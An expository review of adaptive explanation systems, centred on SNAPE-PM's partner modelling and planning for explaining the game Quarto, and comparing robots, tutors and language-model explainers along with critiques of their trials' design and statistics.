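People often give no visible sign that they are lost, so a developer may prefer to let them signal it deliberately. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a working explainer that does this. It explains the board game Quarto in short written sentences, and the user can click a positive or negative smiley, type a question, or do nothing. In Quarto, you win by completing a row of four pieces that share a property, such as size, and your opponent chooses the piece you must place.

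SNAPE-PM extends a program that Robrecht and Kopp presented in *SNAPE* (2023). A revised version appears in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (Robrecht-Hilbig, Kowalski and Kopp, 2026). The 2021 scheme did not specify how an explainer should estimate understanding, measure the shortfall or choose a response. SNAPE-PM has a formula for each, so readers can inspect its assumptions.

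### One full cycle

Suppose the program has just written "Your opponent picks the next piece for you", and the user clicks the negative smiley. The program then goes through these steps:

1. It lowers its estimate of how well she understands that rule.
2. It updates four more general estimates: her expertise with board games, her cognitive load (how much of her working memory is in use), her attentiveness and her cooperativeness.
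3. It sets up a decision problem, which consists of the facts it still has to get across, the ways it could present them, and the likely effect of each.
4. It searches for the best next step, which might be to rephrase the rule.
5. It writes "It is not you who picks the piece, it is your opponent", and waits for her reaction.

If she starts typing, the explanation pauses. In the 2026 version, a small language model (Gemma 3) then identifies the type of question and the fact it concerns, so that the program can choose a suitable answer.

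### What the program keeps track of

The partner model has two parts. The first is a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "Quarto – is – board game". Each fact has a complexity rating from 1 to 3 and a list of preconditions, which are other facts that help the user understand it. Each fact also belongs to a block of related facts, such as those about the board. These labels stay fixed, while the level of understanding attached to each fact changes during the conversation.

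The preconditions solve one problem with the 2021 scheme because they specify which points depend on which. But each fact still has only one score, so a false belief about who picks the piece can get the same score as not knowing.

The second part is a dynamic Bayesian network, like the one Buschmeier and Kopp used to interpret feedback. Each estimate also depends on its own previous value, so one click doesn't erase the effect of earlier evidence. For each of the four general estimates, SNAPE-PM assigns probabilities to three levels: low, medium and high.

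| Estimate | Evidence | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Whether she gives positive feedback | – |
| Cognitive load | Whether she types more slowly and deletes more than she usually does | Expertise |
| Attentiveness | Whether she gives any feedback, positive or negative | – |
| Cooperativeness | Whether she types a question or comment | Attentiveness |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that low, medium and high expertise are equally likely at first, and that people at these levels click to give positive feedback after 20%, 40% and 60% of sentences. After one positive click, the probabilities become 17%, 33% and 50%. If the levels count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the average expertise estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Without the click, it would fall to 0.39.

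The program therefore treats silence as evidence of low expertise, although a user who knows many board games may be silent because they are reading. A positive click also shows only that the user claims to understand. With buttons, the program doesn't have to interpret faces, but users may still wrongly believe they have understood.

### How it chooses the next sentence

SNAPE-PM models the choice as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions. It has four components: the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to a given new state, and the reward for each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, not on how that state came about.

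Here the state includes the facts in the current block, the user's level of understanding of each, any question the user has asked, and the four general estimates. The program can introduce a new fact, deepen one already introduced, or answer a question. It can introduce a fact with a plain statement or a comparison, and deepen it by rephrasing it, adding information, or giving an example or a comparison.

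The probabilities in an ordinary Markov decision process stay the same throughout, but in SNAPE-PM they depend on the partner model, so the program builds a new process each time that model changes. Robrecht and colleagues call this a non-stationary process.

Most of the rewards are penalties. The penalty for introducing a fact is 1 minus the user's average level of understanding of its preconditions, so it is small when she already understands them. The penalty for deepening a fact is 1 plus its distance in the graph from the last fact mentioned, which discourages jumping between distant facts. There is no penalty for answering a question she has asked, but a large one for answering a question she hasn't.

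The easiest next step isn't always the best one. Suppose a novice has heard that the pieces differ in size, colour and shape, and her understanding of this fact is at 0.575. The program still has to introduce the winning row, which depends on this fact and is next to it in the graph. Suppose also that each fact needs a level of 0.75, that the program has to rephrase both to reach it, and that rephrasing the first raises its level to 0.94.

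| Order | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the row, rephrase it, go back and rephrase the properties | 0.43 + 1 + 2 | 3.43 |
| Rephrase the properties, introduce the row, rephrase it | 1 + 0.06 + 1 | 2.06 |

The first plan starts with the cheaper step but costs more overall, so the program has to look ahead. With many facts and several ways to present each, it would take too long to compare every possible order. SNAPE-PM instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of them and repeats four steps:

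1. Selection: starting from the current state, it follows a path through the continuations it has already tried, usually preferring those that have done well but sometimes giving others a chance.
2. Expansion: it adds a step it has not tried yet.
3. Simulation: it plays out the rest using a simple default rule.
4. Backpropagation: it passes the result back to every step on the path, so that their scores improve or worsen.

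After many rounds, the program picks the two best steps, or the three best in the 2026 version. If these are the same type and concern closely related facts, it can combine them in one utterance. To keep the search fast enough for conversation, it considers only one block at a time and leaves out steps that make no sense, such as introducing a fact twice.

The search calculates outcomes for a listener who behaves as the program assumes. More computing time would bring its plan closer to the best one for that listener, but would not correct a mistaken assumption about the real listener.

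### What the formulas do

When the program introduces a fact, it predicts the level of understanding from the user's estimated expertise E and the fact's complexity c:

- Plain statement: (1 + αE/c) / 2, where α is set to 0.5.
- Comparison with another game: (1 + E²/c) / 2.

For a fact of complexity 1, these become (1 + 0.5E)/2 and (1 + E²)/2.

| Estimated expertise | Plain statement | Comparison |
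|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.545 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The preference switches at 0.5. Greater complexity brings the two predictions closer together but does not move the switching point. The switch reflects the assumption that comparisons such as "In contrast to chess, you do not decide which figure to use next" help people who know other games but may confuse beginners.

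The assumption is plausible, but the program applies it crudely. It infers expertise from positive clicks, so it may offer a comparison with chess to a listener who has clicked often but never played chess. The program cannot yet use typed remarks such as "I often play board games" to revise its estimate of her expertise.

Both formulas also start at 0.5, so the program treats any fact it has just stated as half-understood, even by a complete beginner. In the original SNAPE, Robrecht and Kopp counted a fact as understood once its value passed 0.75. By that standard, one comparison would be enough for a fact to count as understood by a user with an estimated expertise of 0.75, even if she gave no response.

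The program sets the target complexity of each utterance at (1 − L) × 5, where L is the estimated cognitive load. At a load of 0.6, the target is 2, so the program can present two connected facts of complexity 1 or one fact of complexity 2. At a load of 0.2, the target is 4.

The formulas for deepening are less convincing. For a fact at level U, Robrecht and colleagues print these in the 2025 paper:

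- Rephrasing or example: U + (1 − U)/2 + αE/c.
- Additional information or comparison: U + (1 − U)/2 + E²/c.

For a novice with an expertise of 0.3 and a simple fact at 0.575, the formulas give sensible predictions of 0.94 and 0.88. But for a user with an expertise of 0.75 and a fact at 0.69, they give 1.22 and 1.41, though the scale should end at 1. The program could cap these results at 1, but then all four ways of deepening the fact would look equally effective for this user. The original SNAPE avoided the problem by multiplying the remaining shortfall from 1 by a fraction. Its formula for repeating a fact gives 0.87 in the same case.

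The choice between moves also depends on how likely each is to succeed. If A is the estimated attentiveness, the program puts the chance of success at (1 + A)/2 for a rephrasing and at A for an example. At an attentiveness of 0.54, these are 77% and 54%. Since both moves bring the same gain if they succeed, an example can never be better than a rephrasing, and the same applies to comparisons and additional information. In the original SNAPE, an example was less likely to succeed than a repetition but brought a larger gain if it did, so the program had to weigh likelihood against gain.

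### Which assumptions come from data

Some parts of the model are based on observations of people. Robrecht and Kopp took the blocks of facts from recordings of people explaining Quarto to each other, and assigned high complexity to facts that had often caused confusion. The types of explanatory move also come from human explanations. The model links expertise to positive feedback based on a study of people using SNAPE, where those who rated their own expertise higher gave more positive feedback. The study found no such relationship for negative feedback.

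Other links are based on more general findings, such as earlier research showing that distracted listeners give less feedback. That finding supports using feedback to estimate attentiveness, but doesn't establish how much one missing click should lower the estimate.

The designers set the remaining numbers by hand, including the 0.5 for α, the 5 in the capacity formula and the 0.75 threshold in the original SNAPE. They also chose the shapes of the formulas and the rewards. No experiment established that the benefit of a comparison grows with the square of expertise, or that people begin to prefer comparisons at exactly 0.5. Robrecht and colleagues leave it to future work to collect data on how often users give feedback and adjust the Bayesian network to fit.

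Setting numbers by hand is reasonable for a first version, and it makes them easy to change. But the program's behaviour then mainly reflects its designers' beliefs about good explanations. To support those beliefs, researchers would have to show that people learn less with different numbers.

The graph would be the hardest part to transfer to the job seeker's case. The other components are not specific to Quarto, but to build a new graph, somebody would have to list the facts behind her recommendation, with their complexity and preconditions. The rules of a board game are known and do not change, whereas nobody has an equally reliable list of the reasons for a deep-learning recommender's output.

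### The simulated listeners

Robrecht and colleagues tested SNAPE-PM on five simulated partners, with 140 interactions for each. Four of the partners have fixed habits. At each step, the simulation randomly determines whether and how the partner responds, and whether the response is positive or negative.

| Partner | Responds | Responses that are positive | Average length in steps | Average estimated expertise |
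|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 90% | 90% | 135 | 0.79 |
| Ron | 40% | 80% | 173 | 0.61 |
| Harry | 60% | 30% | 375 | 0.47 |
| Neville | 80% | 30% | 482 | 0.47 |

The program treated each simulated listener differently. It mostly introduced new facts to Hermione and Ron, while with Harry and Neville it mostly expanded on facts it had already introduced. It gave Hermione additional information more often than it rephrased, and did the reverse for Harry.

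Neville responds more often than Harry but received longer explanations. This is probably because he gives negative feedback at 56% of steps, compared with Harry's 42%, and each negative response lowers the program's estimate of his understanding. In the 2026 version, a sentence stays on the screen for five to eight seconds, so 482 steps would take 40 to 64 minutes. That is a long time for explaining the rules of a board game, given that stating every fact once takes 80 turns.

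According to the formulas, plain statements should have had a small advantage for Harry and Neville, whose estimated expertise averaged slightly below 0.5, but the program introduced facts to them more often with comparisons. At 0.47, the predictions for plain statements and comparisons differ by less than 0.01, which a search based on samples may not detect reliably. The estimates also varied during the conversation and were sometimes above 0.5.

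The fifth partner, Luna, changes her behaviour every 30 steps. When she kept responding often but her responses became mostly negative, the estimate of her expertise dropped quickly. When she responded at only 30% of steps and her responses became mostly positive, the estimate rose very slowly. The program can therefore follow a change in a talkative user, but may treat a quiet expert as a novice for much of the explanation.

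The original SNAPE could also correct a wrong initial assumption about its partner. Robrecht and Kopp combined three starting assumptions with three patterns of feedback. Given the same feedback pattern, SNAPE ended with roughly the same estimate of the partner's expertise whatever the starting assumption. It made most of the correction in the first few blocks.

These results don't show that anyone understands more. Whenever Neville responds, there is a 70% chance that the response is negative, whatever the program has just said. Neville has no memory and cannot learn, so a program that chose its sentences at random would have received the same kind of feedback. The explanation ends when the program's own estimates are high enough, so its length measures how the program reacts to feedback, not how long a person needs to learn Quarto.

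The very small p-values that Robrecht and colleagues report only confirm that the program treats the partners differently, as it was designed to. The simulations tested the estimate of cognitive load even less, because all the partners had the same distribution of typing behaviour. The average estimates ranged only from 0.20 to 0.31.

Robrecht and colleagues call the use of simulated users a severe limitation. In a related study with another agent, people gave little feedback, and typed comments or questions made up at most about 10% of that feedback, compared with up to 60% in explanations between people. The simulated users Hermione and Neville type something at 40% of steps, so they are probably much more forthcoming than most users. The 2026 version reminds users to respond after five turns without feedback.

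Another difficulty in the sample conversations from the original SNAPE is that the program detects a problem without identifying what it is. Harry responds negatively to "Quarto has a game board". The program later returns to this fact and tells him that the board is made of wood and stands on the table. Both statements are true and linked to the right fact, but neither seems likely to help someone who hasn't understood what the board is for.

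The program made the opposite choice with Hermione. It mentioned the "stable", the area beside the board for unused pieces, and then repeated the point. When she did not respond either time, it assumed she had understood and moved on. An expert might have understood, but someone who had stopped reading might also have been silent. Only trials with people, such as the one in which 199 participants used SNAPE-PM or a simpler version, can show how often such guesses are right.

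### Rules and behaviour trees

A designer could also write rules that directly specify what the explainer should do in each situation. One way to organise these rules is a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the program runs through repeatedly. It might first check whether the listener is paying attention, then whether she has acknowledged the last point, and go on to the next point only if both are true.

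*Modelling Adaptive Presentations in Human-Robot Interaction using Behaviour Trees* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2019) uses a behaviour tree for a robot that presents a painting. The tree organises attention, turn-taking, feedback and speech on different levels, so the robot can react in real time. Users found the adaptive robot more engaging than a fixed version but did not remember more. *Do You Follow?* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023) combines a behaviour tree with a knowledge graph in a fully automated presenter.

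A tree is easier to read and check than SNAPE-PM's search, and it can react without calculating long-term consequences, but the designer has to anticipate the situations and decide which response takes priority. SNAPE-PM can find a good order for facts by itself, as in the example of the winning row. This should matter most when an explanation has many connected facts, and very little when the job seeker only needs to know where to send a form.

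### SHIFT, a scoring table for robots

*SHIFT* (Groß, Richter and Wrede, 2025) also relies on rules, but adds a method for learning from mistakes. It helps a robot decide how to phrase an instruction. The robot can say what to do ("Crush the pill"), what not to do ("Do not break the pill"), or both. It can also hesitate with an "mhm", which is meant to win back the listener's attention and give them time to think.

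The system observes three things: whether the person's mental capacity is high or low, whether her gaze is focused, uncertain or distracted, and which of five categories describes how she did on the task before. This gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 possible combinations. A table assigns each observation a score of 0 or 1 for negation and another for hesitation. For a person with low capacity and a focused gaze who is new to the task, the scores total 0 out of 3 for negation and 2 out of 3 for hesitation, so the robot hesitates and gives a direct instruction. The table reduces the 30 combinations to six states, each with its own type of instruction.

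Groß and colleagues derived the scores from earlier research, which had mostly examined the strategies one at a time. Because the table might be wrong for some people, they added Q-learning, a method in which the system records how well each action has worked in each state and gradually chooses the better ones more often. Its reward depends on whether the person completes the task correctly and how quickly, which is better evidence than a nod or a smiley.

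They tested this with four simulated users over 100 interactions each, averaging the results of 500 runs. User A behaved as the table predicts, while B, C and D departed from it in one, two and three respects. The measure was how long the system took to make up for its early mistakes:

| Simulated user | Starting from the table | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 interactions | 63 interactions |
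| B | 11 interactions | 14 interactions |
| C | 75 interactions | Not within 100 |
| D | Not within 100 | Not within 100 |

The table helps even when it is partly wrong, but the system learns slowly for the people who most need it to depart from the table, and a job seeker would have left long before the 75th attempt. Unlike SNAPE-PM's partners, these simulated users responded to the robot's choices, so the simulation could test whether the system learns. It still couldn't show which choices help real people, because Groß and colleagues had decided in advance what would work for each simulated user.

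Groß, Richter and colleagues then tested SHIFT with 30 people (*Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks*, 2025). A robot guided them through 20 tasks on a touchscreen, such as preparing tablets for imaginary patients. Half received instructions selected by SHIFT, and the other half always received direct instructions. The SHIFT group made 86 errors and the other group 112, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Among people the system judged to be distracted, those given only a negation made slightly more errors than those given a direct instruction (38% against 35%).

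The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting. The second group never heard a negation or a hesitation, so the SHIFT group might have done better because "Do not break the pill, crush it" is a clearer instruction. A third group that received the same variety of instructions at random would have separated the two effects. Learning couldn't have corrected the table within 20 tasks either, since Groß and colleagues estimate that it would need more than 50 tasks to do better than their hand-made rules.

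### Leaving it to a language model

A general-purpose language model could do the whole job without a graph, a Bayesian network or a search. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues object that language models reason poorly, make things up, and don't reveal how they reach their decisions, even when asked. The objection about reasoning is weak against today's leading models, which reason far better than those in the 2024 and 2025 studies the paper cites.

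The objection about transparency is stronger. A developer can look up why SNAPE-PM offered a comparison, see that it had estimated the user's expertise at 0.75, and change the formula. Researchers can also switch off one estimate, such as attentiveness, and measure whether people learn less. They could not easily do that with a human explainer, or with a language model whose representation of the user is spread across its internal workings.

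A language model can make much better use of what people write than SNAPE-PM can. If a user types "Slow down, I think I lost you", it can slow down and ask where she got lost. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues list this as something SNAPE-PM cannot yet do. They also found that SNAPE-PM sometimes identified a user's question correctly but explained something else first, when the answer was complex and she had not yet grasped what it depended on. There may have been a good reason for this order, but the user had no way of knowing it. TRR 318's Project A01, which continues this research, is now studying metacommunication, in which an explainer comments on the conversation itself. The program could then tell the user that it will answer her question after one more point.

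The two designs can also be combined. SNAPE-PM already uses a language model to interpret typed questions. A more capable model could also identify misunderstandings and phrase the replies, while the graph determines which facts the explanation may contain. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues have not yet compared their program with one run entirely by a language model. A fair test would give both programs the same facts about Quarto and let users ask them the same kinds of questions, so that any difference in learning would come from how each program chooses and presents those facts.

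## Controlled trials of adaptive explainers with people

After the simulations, the designers of SNAPE-PM tried the program on people. In February 2026 they published an online experiment with 199 participants in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling*. Each participant learned the game from one of three versions of the program:

- The fixed version stated every fact once in a plain sentence, and participants could only read.
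- The knowledge-only version let participants click smileys and type questions. It updated its estimate of which facts they had understood, but kept its four general estimates, such as expertise and attentiveness, at preset values.
- The full version updated all of these estimates.

The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In a pilot, some participants apparently used chatbots to fill in the questionnaire, so the researchers added a question about the colour of a word, which a text-only model could not see.

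After the explanation, participants answered 32 test items. Some tested whether they knew a rule, and others asked them to choose what to do in the middle of a game. The researchers calculated one score for general understanding and another for deep understanding.

| | Fixed | Knowledge-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 80 | 147 | 146 |
| General understanding: advantage over fixed | – | 0.32 | 0.46 |
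| Corrected p-value | – | 0.194 | 0.028 |
| Deep understanding: advantage over fixed | – | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Corrected p-value | – | 0.238 | 0.036 |

The advantages are in standard deviations, calculated from the published t values (differences divided by their standard errors) and a group size of about 66. Only the full version did significantly better than the fixed one, with t = 2.636 for general understanding and t = 2.548 for deep understanding.

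This does not show that the additional estimates helped, because the two adaptive versions did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between them was about 0.14 standard deviations, and a trial would need more than 800 people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. The knowledge-only version may have fallen just short of significance.

The preset values also make that version a poor baseline for testing whether the extra estimates help. It set expertise at 0.75 for everybody, and at that level the program's formulas favour comparisons with other games, which may confuse beginners. A preset of 0.4 might have worked just as well as tracking each person's expertise.

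Participants' opinions of the explanations differed less than their test scores. Average ratings over 13 questions were about the same for all three versions, as were ratings of satisfaction and subjective understanding. People who could click and type felt more in control than the others, who could do neither, but they found the explanation less consistent than the fixed one. The full version also scored lower than the fixed one for relevance and structure, but with 13 questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

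### The extra turns

The adaptive versions took over 80% more turns than the fixed one. At five to eight seconds per sentence, the fixed explanation lasted about 7 to 11 minutes and the full adaptive version about 12 to 19, plus any time spent typing. In that time, participants read rephrasings, examples and comparisons that the fixed group never saw. They could also ask about anything they didn't understand, and the program's reminders to respond may have kept them alert.

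Each of these differences could raise test scores even if the program's model of the person were useless. A fixed explanation that repeated the hardest rules for everyone might have achieved the same result. The trial therefore supports the claim that people learn more from a longer, interactive explanation of Quarto than from a short one they can only read, but it doesn't show that choosing sentences to suit each person helped them learn.

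The full version took 146.2 turns on average and the version that tracks only knowledge took 147.4, a difference of less than 1% that was not statistically significant. The length of the full version also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 49 turns. These figures do not support Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues' additional conclusion that the full version shortens the explanation and is therefore more efficient.

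The full version combined several facts in one utterance significantly more often, in 6.5% of turns compared with 5.7%, or about one more combined utterance per explanation. Both adaptive versions took people much more time than the fixed version, which may be worthwhile for someone who wants to play well.

### Giving one person another person's explanation

A yoked design can separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of receiving more material. The program adapts its explanation to one member of each pair of participants, then gives the other member the same sentences in the same order.

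Suppose Anna clicks the negative smiley at the rule about who picks the next piece, and the program rephrases the rule. Ben, who is paired with her in the experiment, later gets the same rephrasing at the same point, whether or not he needs it. Their explanations are equally long and have the same number of examples. If people in Anna's position learn more than people in Ben's, the extra content cannot be the reason. If both groups learn the same amount, the designers could drop the monitoring and give everyone the longer explanation.

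Typed questions complicate this because Ben would notice if the program ignored his, and he might give up. It would be better to answer both partners' questions and copy only the steps that the program takes without being asked. The trial would then test the contested part of social XAI.

Ben might also do badly because an explanation fitted to Anna is worse for him than an ordinary one. A complete trial would therefore include a well-written fixed explanation of about the same length, which is what a designer would use instead of an adaptive one.

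In *Zone out no more*, D'Mello, Mills and colleagues ran a yoked trial of a system that monitored readers' eye movements. Their 104 students read a 57-page text about the surface tension of liquids. Whenever a student turned the page, the system used her eye movements to estimate the probability that her mind had wandered. The higher the estimate, the more likely the system was to ask her a question about the page. If she answered wrongly, it suggested rereading the page and asked again. Her partner in the control group got questions on the same pages, regardless of his own eye movements.

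Timing the questions to the reader's gaze made no difference overall. On new test items, the students whose own gaze triggered the questions got 57.6% right, and their partners got 58.1%.

The researchers found a difference on some pages. Where the detector suggested that only the control student's mind had wandered, the gaze-triggered group scored 64% and the control group 49%. Where it suggested that only the gaze-triggered student's mind had wandered, the scores were about equal. D'Mello and colleagues infer that a question at the right moment made up for the lapse. This is plausible, because control students were less likely to get a question when only their own attention had slipped. But the researchers divided the pages using the detector's estimates, so these comparisons were not randomized. Any benefit was also too small or too rare to raise the overall score.

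The system's detector was imperfect. In earlier data, it had caught 72% of the pages with mind wandering and raised a false alarm on 35% of the others. Some students also adapted to the system by skimming for keywords they expected in the next question, which is a poor way to learn about surface tension. Mind wandering is a failure of attention, so the result is little evidence of what a system could achieve by detecting misunderstandings.

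*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a newer experiment on explanations of recommendations, found a large benefit from ordering the information to fit the individual. People answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order came from their own profile, built from past behaviour, and 66.0% when it came from another user's. With an order not based on any individual's profile, they answered 63.9% correctly, so receiving another user's order did not in itself lower comprehension.

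This is close to a yoked design, and it shows that fitting an explanation to the person can matter a great deal. But the system relied on an existing profile of each person and did not adjust the order while they read, so the finding supports personalisation rather than adaptation during the explanation. An employment service would have no such profile of a job seeker who had never used it.

Unequal content is also a problem in research on interactive explanations of AI. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues point out that interactive versions often give people more information than the static versions they are compared with. When they gave 64 people equivalent information but different degrees of control over it, objective understanding did not differ.

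### Earlier programs, robots and tutors

SNAPE-PM's predecessor was more successful. *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp, 2023) compared three versions of a program: one that adapted dynamically, one that adapted only statically (which is closer to personalisation), and one that did not adapt. Both adaptive versions improved general understanding, but only the dynamic one significantly improved deep understanding.

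That pattern suggests that updating the partner model during the explanation may help most with the harder parts of the game. But as in the later trial, a significant result for one version and not for another doesn't establish that the two differ. Both experiments also came from the same laboratory and used the same game, so they don't show whether the benefit extends to other topics.

Robots that present paintings have produced less learning, and the one that Axelsson and Skantze tested in 2019 had no effect on what people remembered. In their 2023 experiment, 43 people listened to a robot talk about two paintings. The robot adapted to the listener for one painting and followed a fixed presentation for the other.

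The adaptive robot classified the listener's speech, head movements and gaze as positive or negative feedback. After negative feedback, it spoke more slowly and presented fewer facts at a time. If it got no clear feedback, it looked at the listener and asked something like "Did you get that?" It treated continued silence as a sign that the listener had not understood. The fixed robot treated all feedback as positive.

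Each presentation lasted at most four minutes, and participants then answered five multiple-choice questions. They did better with the adaptive robot on the three general questions, such as those about the painting's name and artist, but worse on the two about details. Axelsson and Skantze suggest that the adaptive robot repeated basic facts when it referred back to them, or that it sometimes presented too many facts at once.

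The time limit may also have contributed. SNAPE-PM could continue for as long as its estimates required, but the robot had to fit any repetition into the same four minutes, which left less time for details. This is a more realistic test for an explainer whose users are in a hurry, and adapting brought both a gain and a loss under these conditions.

Of the participants, 60% preferred the adaptive robot and 37% the fixed one. The researchers had told them which robot would adapt, so some may have favoured it for that reason. However, people in an earlier experiment preferred the adaptive presentation without being told. Participants were slightly more confident in their answers after the adaptive presentation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). Several found the adaptive robot stressful. One said its questions made him forget what it had just told him, although it asked for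 feedback less than twice per presentation on average.

*Gaze tutor* (D'Mello, Olney and colleagues, 2012) tested a simpler kind of monitoring with 48 students. An animated tutor explained biology topics aloud. If a student looked away from both the tutor and the picture for five seconds, the tutor stopped, told the student to pay attention, and restarted the sentence. This improved learning on questions that required deep reasoning, but only for students with high scholastic aptitude. The comparison version did not react to gaze, so students who looked away got neither the reminder nor the repetition. The researchers did not check whether students who looked away had stopped listening.

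### Language models with instructions to adapt

The case for social XAI needs a harder comparison, which a language model provides because it can answer questions about almost any topic. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) tested whether instructing such a model to adapt improves its explanations. Participants had up to 15 minutes to learn about Quarto, the human sleep cycle or how black holes form from Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters.

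For about half of the participants, the model was prompted only to act as an explainer. For the others, the prompt also included instructions to use monitoring and scaffolding, with definitions of both terms. The analysis included 277 of the 300 people who completed the study.

| | Plain prompt | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived co-construction (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated comprehension before (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
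| Self-rated comprehension after (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Length of conversation | 12 min 26 s | 13 min 25 s |
| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Sentences in each of the model's replies | 17.8 | 12.0 |

With the detailed prompt, the model asked more questions to test what people knew, and people contributed more statements and feedback. They also rated the model as more co-constructive, for example in how much it seemed to care whether they understood, but they did not understand more.

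With about 138 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in objective comprehension runs from roughly 4 percentage points worse to 3 points better. This excludes an advantage as large as SNAPE-PM's, which would have been about 7 points. For enabledness, which the researchers measured with only five questions, the interval is wider, and a benefit of up to about 8 points remains possible.

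People reached the same score with the detailed prompt as with the plain one after reading roughly a fifth less explanation, although their conversations lasted a minute longer. Multiplying the average number of messages by the average reply length gives about 2,000 words with the detailed prompt and 2,450 with the plain one.

The averages could conceal benefits for some people. Fichtel and colleagues note that the detailed prompt produced more high scores and more low scores on the comprehension test, which suggests to them that co-construction can help, but inconsistently. However, the standard deviation was only slightly higher with the detailed prompt (16.6 points) than with the plain one (15.6). If some people gained, others must have lost about as much.

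In the group with the detailed prompt, people who explained more themselves tended to score higher. That would fit the earlier research on self-explanation, but they may have explained more because they already understood the topic.

### Fourteen signs of trouble

Fichtel and colleagues tested whether the model adapted its explanations when people indicated that they had not understood. Software labelled each message in the conversations, and the researchers compared the model's explanations before and after these signals. They reasoned that a good explainer would switch to simpler language.

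They measured this mainly with the Gunning Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and a larger share of long words. They also measured vocabulary variety and information density. The group with the detailed prompt had only 14 available cases.

| Topic | Cases | Average change in the Fog index |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 4 | −10.1% |
| Black holes | 8 | −8.5% |
| Quarto | 2 | +109.4% |
| All | 14 | +7.9% |

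Whether the overall result looks like success or failure depends on whether two conversations about Quarto are included. Without them, the language became about 9% simpler on average. The test has too few cases to establish whether the model adapts well or badly.

Simpler language is also an imperfect sign of scaffolding. Someone who doesn't see why matching pieces win may need an example using a particular row on the board, which could take longer sentences than the original rule. A model could also shorten its sentences but repeat the point that had confused the person.

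Participants in this group sent nearly 1,300 messages, and only about one in 90 clearly signalled a problem. The software may have missed some, but participants did not understand everything, since they got about a quarter of the comprehension statements wrong. As with the robot that gave irrelevant answers about recipes, people seldom said when something had gone wrong.

### Did the model fail, or does adapting add little?

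Fichtel and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the model rather than to co-construction. They argue that adaptation improved learning in earlier research, and that Llama adapted inconsistently. In the nine conversations they read closely, the model with the detailed prompt checked understanding more often, but its adjustments seemed superficial. It also kept asking people which topic they wanted to hear about next, which left much of the steering to them. With the plain prompt, one participant complained that the explanation was "a lot" and asked to take it bit by bit.

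The earlier research supports this argument only moderately. Fichtel and colleagues cite the 2023 Quarto trial, which compared adaptive programs with one that did not adapt at all. They also cite the physics tutor that responded to uncertainty, but its benefit was statistically significant only for some students. In their own trial, both groups could ask whatever they wanted. If most of the benefit of a conversation comes from being able to ask questions, monitoring would add little even if the model did it well.

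The way the study selected participants also made it harder to find a benefit. It excluded people who asked no questions about the topic and paid a bonus to those who showed that they wanted to learn. These are sensible ways to get serious conversations, but an adaptive explainer is supposed to help people who don't ask questions.

The trial therefore shows that telling this model to monitor and scaffold did not help motivated people who asked questions. It cannot show whether competent adaptation would help them, because the model may never have adapted competently. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would first confirm that a model responds differently to people with different misunderstandings. A yoked trial could then test whether those different responses improve learning.

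Llama 3.1 was released in 2024 and is much less capable than the models of late 2026. A current model would probably ask better questions and make fewer mistakes about what a user just wrote. These improvements would also help the plain version, so the advantage of adapting could grow, shrink or stay the same.

Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, observed people trying to understand an opaque AI system with help from a second, conversational AI that ran on GPT-4. This explainer showed some co-constructive behaviour, but only when people engaged it in that way. Whether they did so depended partly on the layout of the interface, the delay before each reply and what they assumed the AI was for. The study was observational and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much these factors affect learning. It suggests that someone who regards the explainer as a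 search box may never give it the evidence it needs to adapt.

### Gaze as extra evidence

An assistant that also tracks where people look can respond to their difficulty before they describe it. Danry and colleagues compared their gaze-aware assistant with an otherwise similar one that used only the text. Each of the 36 people in the analysis read two passages, one about inflation and one about plate tectonics, with a different assistant for each, and discussed each passage aloud after reading it. The text-only assistant also tried to predict which parts would be difficult, which made it a much stronger comparison than a fixed explanation.

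| Test | Questions per person | Text only | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 3 | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Definition of a term | 1 | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Applying concepts | 3 | 49.1% | 51.9% |

Only the improvement in recall, eight more correct answers out of 108, was significant (p = 0.019). The difference was two people for definitions and three answers for applying concepts. Correcting for testing three outcomes would have put the p-value for recall just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gaze information may well have helped, but the evidence that it improved anything beyond memory for facts is weak.

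People's ratings of their own understanding improved by about the same amount with both assistants. They rated the assessment of their reading as more accurate when it used gaze (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.3), and they needed fewer words to get help (57 on average, compared with 83). The gaze-based assistant may have spared them some effort in explaining what they found difficult. In interviews, however, several people said it had mistaken rereading for confusion, and one said the passages they had reread were "the parts I understood the best".

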